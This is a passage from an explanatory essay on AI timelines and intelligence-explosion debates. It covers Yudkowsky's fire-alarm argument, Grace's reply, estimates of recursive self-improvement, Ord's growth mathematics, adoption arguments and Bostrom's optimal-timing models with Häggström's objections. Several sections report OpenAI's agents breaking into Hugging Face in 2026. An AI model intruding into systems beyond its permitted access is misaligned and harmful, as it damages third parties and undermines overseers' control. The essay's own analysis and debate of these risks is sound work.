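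He noticed something similar in MIRI's early fundraising. People who had donated one year usually donated the next, while people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He advises anyone who intends to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best safety scheme they can, and to publish it. One charity's donors are weak evidence about how governments behave, but the advice takes little time to follow and would show whether someone who says "later" means it.

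Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), they distinguish knowing that a technology is coming from knowing when it will arrive. In 1939, Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have said that the first test was six years away.

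People who argue for acting now can point to surprises in AI itself. In 2021, the forecast on the site Metaculus was that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049. The forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Experienced forecasters with strong records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July of that year. These are selected examples, but in all of them progress came sooner than forecasters expected. If that pattern is general, people do know something about the date, because they should expect it to be earlier than the usual forecast.

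Yudkowsky and Soares's newspaper example is weaker. They write that in 1903, a little over two months before the Wrights flew, the *New York Times* confidently predicted that powered flight would take a million years. But the passage they quote is mockery. Its writer reasons from how long evolution might need to produce a bird and says one "might" assume that engineers would need one to ten million years.

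The important change from 2017 is that governments, rather than researchers, now have to act. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late for the international community to do anything. Countries take much longer to reach an agreement than a researcher takes to change projects, so waiting for certainty would be more dangerous. But acting too early would also do more harm. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop AI development, and stopping ten years too soon would mean giving up ten years of AI's benefits, while a researcher who starts ten years too soon may waste some effort. Not knowing the date is therefore a better argument for research than for a halt, unless the danger is also very large.

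### Katja Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the survey that Yudkowsky cited, published the most thorough answer to the essay on the website of her research group, AI Impacts. Grace (2021) argued that people rarely escape danger because of an alarm, so the absence of one matters less than Yudkowsky thinks. She did not predict that an alarm would come.

Fire alarms often fail to get groups to leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to leave. Grace also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, where all ten people who died had been in the restaurant. Some customers there had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay first, though she is unsure how well the evidence supports that explanation.

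She thinks that when alarms do help, it is mostly in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement. In schools and dormitories, they also signal that an authority wants people outside. Most of these effects can be weaker or stronger. A survey in which typical AI researchers give a 5% chance of catastrophe can make it somewhat easier to voice concern, even if it convinces only a few people.

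Grace then looked at how societies had responded to other risks. Only a few scientists were concerned at first about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, but the concern spread despite opposition and led to the Asilomar conference on its safety. Countries began banning the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the evidence in 1976, but smaller groups had already been investigating the problem. She found no moment in either case when everyone suddenly agreed. These examples also count against the law of continued failure, because the institutions involved did respond to partial evidence.

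In her view, concern usually grows through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another agrees, and someone gets up to look. Fear of embarrassment slows this down but does not stop it. She therefore rejects Yudkowsky's choice between acting now and waiting for an alarm that will never come. Someone whose best guess was to do nothing about AI should not change their mind merely because there will be no alarm. They should keep watching the evidence and correct for the pressure to seem relaxed.

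Grace was not sure this pressure is a bias. Three people who each find some smoke mildly puzzling have more information than one, and may be right to worry less. Students in the original experiment said they had concluded that the smoke was something harmless, such as steam. They did not say they were afraid of looking foolish.

Her reply leaves the question of speed open. Concern about the ozone layer had years to build, and people could reverse much of the damage. If an intelligence explosion takes months, the same process could work and still finish too late. Her most practical suggestion is relevant here: people build fire alarms and decide beforehand what everyone should do when one rings. Institutions could do the same for AI, since nobody looks frightened for writing a cautious rule long before an emergency.

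### Could someone have said this in any decade?

If not knowing the date of AGI were enough to make the matter urgent, it would have been urgent since at least 1965, when Good predicted an intelligence explosion. Nobody knew the date then either, and there was no alarm to warn that AGI was close. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that the space industry has no alarm for an alien invasion, because nobody can be sure that aliens exist until the first spaceship appears.

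Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. People would start thinking about it today. This is a good answer to anyone who says that thirty years is too far off to bother with. But the astronomers know that the aliens are coming and when, while nobody knows whether or when AGI will arrive.

The argument from ignorance also requires that the chance of an explosion in the near term be more than negligible. Another reader's comment shows why, using the example of someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. This takes twenty rolls on average, and just before the roll that ends the game, the player still expects to need twenty more. If each roll stands for a year, the chance that the game ends within five years is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With a thousand-sided die, it is about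 0.5%. Neither die gives any warning, but only the first would justify much hurry.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought certain advances would serve as canaries in the coal mine and give people time to react. He compared worry about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweighs everything else. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the comparison fails if the probability is more than tiny. It adds that such warning signs help only if they appear well before AGI arrives.

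Yudkowsky's argument for acting now also requires the premise that the chance of an early explosion is too large to ignore. In 1965 this premise had little support besides Good's reasoning. Measurements of AI research automation and of the returns to research effort now give it far more support. Yudkowsky therefore has to rely on forecasters whose precision he doubts, but he needs a much weaker claim than theirs, because his argument does not depend on whether the right date is 2027 or 2034.

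Some of Yudkowsky's readers did not think the chance of superhuman AI arriving soon mattered so much. One expected the problem of giving AI the right values to take more than fifty years to solve, and thought serious work would make sense even if superhuman AI were certainly a century away. This argument depends on how long the work takes rather than on uncertainty about the date, so it would have justified some work in 1965 too. But people who start very early may prepare for the wrong kind of machine.

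### Whether 2026 supplied the alarm

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Zvi Mowshowitz subtitled *AI #178*, an issue of his newsletter, "A Fire Alarm For General Intelligence". Many people in the industry saw the incident as a warning, according to Digi24's *Peste 1.000 de angajaţi în domeniul AI lansează un apel* (2026), a Romanian report on the open letter that followed.

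In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that such coordination might be necessary. This is almost exactly the function Yudkowsky attributed to a fire alarm. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* had attempted something similar in 2023, aiming to make severe concerns easier to voice.

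The warning from Chan and colleagues came in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, who had signed the July letter, was one of the paper's authors, though Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the incident. By autumn, in *AI #188*, Mowshowitz was describing a "preference cascade" on AI safety, in which people voice a view they had kept quiet once they see others doing so.

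In 2017 Yudkowsky thought that, shortly before AGI arrived, people might find it acceptable to say it was perhaps ten years off. By 2026 senior people at AI companies were saying publicly that full automation of AI research might be only a few years away. Short forecasts had become more socially acceptable than he expected, and the change was gradual, as Grace's account would suggest.

There was still no agreement on what to do. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* stresses that the July letter did not call for a pause or for slowing today's models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang regards safety as an engineering problem and expects the companies to solve it. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advised governments to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to use it as an excuse to entrench American companies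 or escalate rivalry with China. A fire alarm works partly because people lose little by leaving a building and know where the door is, whereas slowing AI would require larger sacrifices and there is no agreed way to do it.

The reaction to METR's November report fits Grace's view that people look for evidence that does not depend on their own judgement. Many observers moved their forecasts earlier, and an exasperated Mowshowitz asked in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) why they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Those companies' commercial interest is one good reason, but people who already believed the companies might also have found it easier to say so once an outside group agreed.

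Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, which is close to Grace's idea of building an alarm. The measures would need agreed triggers, and it can also be unclear whether a trigger has been met. METR, for example, could say only that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

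## The case that there is more time than the alarm suggests

People who expect more time mostly accept that AI is speeding up AI research, but they doubt that the speedup can reinforce itself, or that its effects will reach the rest of society before institutions can adjust. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who was early to predict the rise of solar power and batteries, made the most detailed case for this view in 2026. He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, but he doesn't expect runaway improvement.

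### How strong the loop is

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. Naam expects AI to eventually do its own research without people. But he thinks runaway self-improvement would also need a major conceptual breakthrough, because automated researchers would face the same diminishing returns as human ones.

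In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calls the estimate tentative and cites evidence that large increases in AI activity have produced small increases in research. He reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Each doubling of tokens therefore went with about 7% more experiments. But the number of experiments is a rough measure of progress, because limited computing power caps how many anyone can run, and a researcher with good help might run fewer and choose them better.

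A separate calculation shows what such an estimate depends on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate with no growth in computing power or human labour. They multiply three quantities:

- How much software efficiency improves when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
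- How much capability rises when software becomes more efficient. On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- How much research effort rises with each extra point of capability. Nobody has measured this well.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. This requires the 4.5 points gained by doubling efficiency to roughly double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

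To see whether AI meets that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when any benefit to engineers was too small to establish. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

Fourfold is probably too high. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that researchers' labour had become only 1.6 times as productive. Because progress also depends on computing power, Todd reckons this would speed up AI progress overall by about 1.2 times. Putting these figures into the same formula makes a large difference:

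| Assumed gain over the 16 points | Gain per point | Factor by which the loop is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (staff survey) | 9% | Just under 2 |
| 1.6 times (labour only) | 3% | About 5 |
| 1.2 times (overall progress) | 1% | About 13 |

Naam's range of five to ten falls between the last two rows, so much of the difference between him and Cunningham and colleagues may depend on how much one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity.

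All three rows are averages over more than a year, and the effect is growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and neither does METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a July note on the same model. During a later METR visit, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them twice as productive as a model from a few months before. If fewer than five index points separate the two models, a true doubling would clear the 15% threshold. Self-reports are weak evidence here too, but this one shows how quickly the answer could change.

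Ord has a more general objection to estimates of this kind. Whether progress eventually explodes depends on how capability feeds back into further progress throughout AI development, and that feedback could be weak for a while before it becomes strong. He would treat weak feedback today as only limited evidence against an explosion, and he would also want to know how the strength of the feedback is changing.

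Progress could still be fast even if the loop is weak. Shortly after the release of Mythos Preview, Todd was sceptical that AI had already sped up progress, but he still thought existing trends would probably lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years. With an acceleration, he thought it could take one to two. By his estimates, if Naam is right about the loop today, the world would gain perhaps two years.

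### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam's other main argument is that forecasters rely on tests that are much easier than AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI published data on how often its models completed internal research tasks without human help. The models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were about the same as the average for the year so far.

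METR's benchmark gives much longer time horizons. It put Mythos Preview at about three hours for an 80% success rate. Naam estimated horizons for newer models using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gave about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, 44 times the figure from OpenAI's own research.

Google DeepMind then released similar data, and OpenAI updated its own. Naam used these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to estimate an 80% horizon of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. The index implies horizons 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. At Anthropic, AI helped with or led more than 90% of research and development tasks, but the company's chart showed none that it completed autonomously.

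Some of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using people with general programming skill, while an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam acknowledges this and credits *AI 2027* with warning that benchmark times and real times could differ a lot.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 15 months if real-world horizons doubled every three months and almost three years if they doubled every seven. If the gap stayed the same size, it would only delay the forecasts. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicts. If that continues, forecasters can't turn a benchmark trend into a date by adding a constant delay.

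Researchers probably give models messier tasks as the models improve, which would explain at least part of the slow growth, because it would hold down the success rate even while the models became more useful. A model can also speed up research without working alone. One that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day. Naam's data are therefore stronger evidence against an early handover of research to AI than against the speedup METR found at Anthropic, where people still direct the work. The data also come mainly from OpenAI and Google, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data of the same quality.

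### The rising cost of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. They also fitted an economic model of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Noah Smith, who summarises their work on his blog Noahpinion, doubts that the whole dispute matters much for policy.

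Naam adds that Garicano and Imas attribute much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and leave open how much came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics of METR's investigation made a similar observation, that Anthropic's spending on computing power seemed to be growing even faster than its capabilities. METR, though, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Both views could be right, because a company also spends money on experiments, staff and AI agents.

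Rising costs do not show that the loop will fail. Chan and colleagues assume that ideas get harder to find, and most of their estimates still allow progress to accelerate after full automation. Eth and Davidson (2025) likewise argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Both sides should expect each new idea to cost more. They disagree about whether AI's ability to find ideas will improve faster than ideas get harder to find, and past spending by mostly human teams can't settle that.

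More capable AI can also bring in revenue and investment, which buy the computing power to make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a further feedback loop, though a slower one. Chips, electricity and capital could all run short before the loop had much effect. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

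Companies might make up for the difficulty of finding new ideas by running huge numbers of AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks experiments with teams of agents point to far smaller gains. More agents get through separate problems faster, but on harder problems the benefit often flattens out quickly. He finds logarithmic or worse returns in the larger teams. With logarithmic returns, going from a million agents to ten million adds no more than going from ten to a hundred. If every doubling of software efficiency needs a fixed percentage more research, returns that weak cannot sustain the loop.

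Naam wishes there were more data, and he extends his curves to a billion agents, far beyond any of the experiments. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, also seems to count against his argument, since it used around 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks AI research is much like the mathematics AI now does so well, because persistence and connecting distant ideas help in both and researchers can check the results. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. Naam replies that no one can tell from the size of the Navier–Stokes team what the additional agents contributed. Finding that out would require a comparison with a much smaller team on the same problem.

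Patel's analogy is strongest where answers are easy to check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can generate mathematics problems, keep the ones with verifiable answers and train on them. Few fields outside mathematics and coding make good examples so easy to produce. Unless AI learns from far fewer examples, people would have to keep providing data from the real world, which takes time. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction also grows with scale, because adding compute and agents produces more loss and repetition. It draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

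These limits could produce an explosion in some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration, in tasks such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. If AI improved only some of the algorithms that a model depends on, the neglected ones would hold back the rest, and the acceleration could end as a growth spurt. But it might also spread, because an AI that was superhuman only at improving algorithms could discover a way to learn from very little data, which would remove the bottleneck that Transformer describes.

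### Thorstad's philosophical case

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI would increase its general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond any human. This is a stronger claim than most people in the 2026 debate defend. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead. Good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and computing hardware has physical limits.

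Thorstad also argues that intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the resources put into it. For decades computing power grew exponentially, while computers' performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting improved roughly linearly. Defenders of the hypothesis often assume that a given gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines, but he thinks they have not shown this.

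A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, uses chess to make a similar objection to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If a machine's rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence rises only slightly faster than linearly. The author finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, and puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

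Ord's treatment of chess weakens these arguments. Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithms of a more basic quantity that gives the odds of one player beating another. So when a machine's Elo rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who says that intelligence is growing slowly, or that it is accelerating, has to justify their choice of scale.

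*Rebooting the singularity* argues in reply to Thorstad that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one. If so, Thorstad could be right about the hypothesis he attacks without giving people much reason to relax. His demand for evidence is still a good objection to confident predictions, because the published estimates of the returns to research effort are wide enough to include both an explosion and a fizzle.

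### Very fast growth without an asymptote

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being a singularity, in which capability goes to infinity at a particular date. In the simple growth equation, any exponent above 1 produces both. But if capability A improves at a rate proportional to A × log(A), it outgrows every exponential and is still finite at every date.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish an improvement before that improvement can help with the next. Suppose the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes, is always six months. The first round multiplies capability by 2, the next by 4, then by 8 and by 16, so after two years capability is 1,024 times its starting level. Capability took six months to double at first, and by the fourth round it doubles every month and a half on average. This is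 faster than exponential growth, but only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date, each with a finite gain, so there is never a vertical asymptote, however large the gains become.

For an asymptote, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time. That requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and to do so quickly enough:

| Length of successive rounds | Gain in each round | Vertical asymptote? |
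|---|---|---|
| 6 months every time | Multiplied by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | No |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on (6 divided by the round number) | Any finite gain | No, because the total time has no limit |
| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on (halving) | One unit | Yes, after 12 months |

The last row has by far the smallest gains, yet it is the only one with an asymptote. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

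He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that organises its work, in seconds, but the scaffold accounts for only a small part of what makes it better at research. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over from people, settle into a fast exponential at machine speed, and then level off. It might level off well below the limits of intelligence, for instance because it was limited by the available hardware or training data.

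Ord does not conclude that rapid self-improvement would be safe or manageable. In the six-month example, capability would reach about 36 quadrillion times its starting level after five years, even without an asymptote. He thinks even a simple tenfold speedup would be dangerous, because faster research could leave safety work and public understanding behind, and larger jumps between models would give people fewer chances to learn from problems in weaker systems. His result rules out a mathematical extreme that hardly anyone expects, and it provides little reason to believe there is more time. It does show that generation times are worth measuring, and he suggests requiring AI companies to report them.

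### The time that adoption takes

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even very capable AI changes little until people use it. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into reliable products, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors brought factories large gains only after decades, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, which would give courts, regulators and employers time to respond.

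Narayanan defended the framework again at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. According to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he considers it correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and he names recursive self-improvement as one possible cause. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and people to need skills that complement what AI can do. He noted that software engineers and AI researchers were among the first to need to adapt.

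The exception matters here because an intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, where adoption is fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would hold back an intelligence explosion only by reducing the revenue that pays for more chips. In Noahpinion, Noah Smith also disputes that adoption is always gradual. He cites research on electricity and computerised machines which suggests that, once a technology becomes useful enough for a particular purpose, it quickly affects productivity there.

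Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger as a claim about jobs and the economy. A new model cannot reorganise every workplace in the month of its release, even if it is far better than the last. But some dangers don't depend on workplaces adopting AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though no hospital or court had adopted them. Slow adoption can also delay protection, because new security systems, laws and methods of oversight have to spread through the same institutions.

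## The case for reaching superintelligence sooner

Nick Bostrom, who once compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, has recently drawn attention to the people who will die before superintelligence arrives. About 170,000 people die every day, or around 62 million a year, and superintelligence might be able to cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. If so, reaching it soon is urgent, whereas people who expect more time usually treat it as good news. Bostrom answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

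In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper, Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would give people alive now the longest and best lives they can expect. He counts only these people's interests, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, people who might be born later would count too, so human extinction would be a far greater loss, but he leaves that analysis for future work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He says that his answer does not by itself support any particular policy.

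### The surgery comparison

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthy years. It might make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though the patient could die in the meantime. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use, because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home safely and, he argues, humanity has no such option.

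In this comparison, the disease is ordinary ageing and death, and the more skilful surgeon is progress in AI safety. It is a good answer to anyone who treats life without superintelligence as free of risk. But a failed operation kills only the patient, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone and prevent any later generations. Patients can also refuse surgery, while individuals could not opt out of a launch.

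### The simplest model

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average.

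Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. Even with a 90% chance of catastrophe, people could expect 140 more years on average, because the few cases of success are so long.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall from 97% to 33%. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections. But the model assumes that everybody gets the treatment and that nothing worse than death can happen. Readers discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong questioned both assumptions. One pointed out that people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

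### How long to wait

The next model allows for a delay, during which safety researchers reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile people go on dying at a rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to a rule that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the death rate after a success (about 0.0007), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk falls to 19%. At that point, another year of safety work would remove about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch, so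 waiting would lose about as much as it gained.

In the model, the best wait is only eight months if the starting risk is 20%, and a little over nine years if it is 50%. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and safety work is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. If researchers remove only 1% of the risk each year, people facing a 50% risk do best to launch immediately, because too many of them would die while the odds barely improved. If researchers remove 90% a year, the best wait is under two years, since they soon finish most of the work.

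The model's assumed death rate is too high for short delays. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rate is too high because the model spreads deaths evenly over everybody's remaining life, whereas most people who die in any given year are old. Putting 0.8% into his formula lengthens the best wait at a 20% starting risk from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. But the case for waiting only a few months at that level of risk depends largely on the simplified death rate.

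### Discounting and quality of life

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. Bostrom allows for this with a moderate discount rate of 3% a year, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as a year of life today. Discounting reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33, and the 40 years to 18. The highest risk worth taking in an all-or-nothing choice then falls from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 72%.

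Bostrom's last adjustment allows that each extra year may be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, even though their average remaining life is the same either way. The table gives the best waiting time under each set of assumptions if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
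|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discounting, and life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, but extra years are worth less to those who have many | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These delays are too long for the paper to be fairly called a case for speed regardless of risk, but the launches are still very dangerous. In the last row, someone who starts with a 50% risk and waits 8.4 years launches with about a 20% chance of killing everyone.

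One LessWrong reader objected that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch best in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", but replied that his fuller models do not give that result. His formulas support this, since with 10% safety progress and 3% discounting, an immediate launch is best only when the risk is below about 34%, however good the outcome would be. A better outcome makes it more important to survive until the launch, but also more important that the launch succeeds.

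The best date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live through a long delay, so an earlier launch suits them better. Bostrom argues that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore move faster. One objection is that people who reach 70 have already had a full life, which would favour the young and a later date. Bostrom replies that old age seems to have little to offer mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

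### Fast to the capability, slow to deploy

In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety work proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom then separates the time until people can build it from any pause before they deploy it widely. Safety researchers can only study weaker systems until the real one exists, but then they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects a burst of safety progress at that point, followed by slower gains as researchers run out of easy problems.

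In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. After that it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before slowing further. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If nobody can change when the capability arrives, the best pause is just under four months, and the launch comes after 5.3 years with a risk of about 8%. If people can hurry, the best plan is to get the capability immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching with a risk of about 10%. Hurrying brings the benefits four years earlier and adds about two percentage points to the chance that everyone dies.

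Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It relies on the burst of safety progress being as large after a sprint as after five years of preparation. That seems doubtful, because researchers who had spent those years developing tests and theories would probably make more progress in their first few months with the real system.

The plan also relies on somebody being able to stop. Bostrom favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. Such a lead might cover the four-month pause but not the 1.3-year one. An intelligence explosion would make pausing harder. If AI had made research ten times faster, rivals would make ten months of progress at the old pace during each month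 of a pause. Clark writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, where grabbing too early hurts and grabbing too late is useless.

Bostrom gives several reasons for not pausing earlier. If nothing bad happened, people might be less willing to pause again when it mattered. Research might move into military programmes or to less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could leap forward when it ended. A temporary halt could also become a permanent ban, which he would consider a disaster in itself. One reader objected that most of these describe a failed pause, and that a well-enforced one would avoid them. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these risks are, so they are good reasons to design a pause carefully but little help in judging whether an early one would do more harm than good.

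He also considers the case where developers can test the system during the pause. They then do better to follow a rule than to set a date, launching soon if the tests go well and waiting if they go badly. He adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Bostrom is among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI and that Bostrom's paper dismayed him. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", arguing that readers will take the results as advice and Bostrom can then say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for which analysis they publish now and which they put off to a future that may never come.

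When a LessWrong reader raised a similar worry, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper without its qualifications. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it could be one component of a better view and so was worth studying separately. Studying a view this way is normal in philosophy, but his abstract makes the misreading more likely because it opens with the surgery comparison before explaining whose interests he is counting.

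Häggström also objects that launching immediately comes out best in some cases even when the risk is 95%. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety work makes no progress. With 3% discounting, the best choice in that case is never to launch.

His point about consent is harder to answer. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree to the launch, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper, but he told another critic that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and that people can study the trade-offs without first settling who should choose. The second point is true, but it means the calculations cannot show that a company or government would be entitled to go ahead.

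### Killing most people to extend the lives of a few

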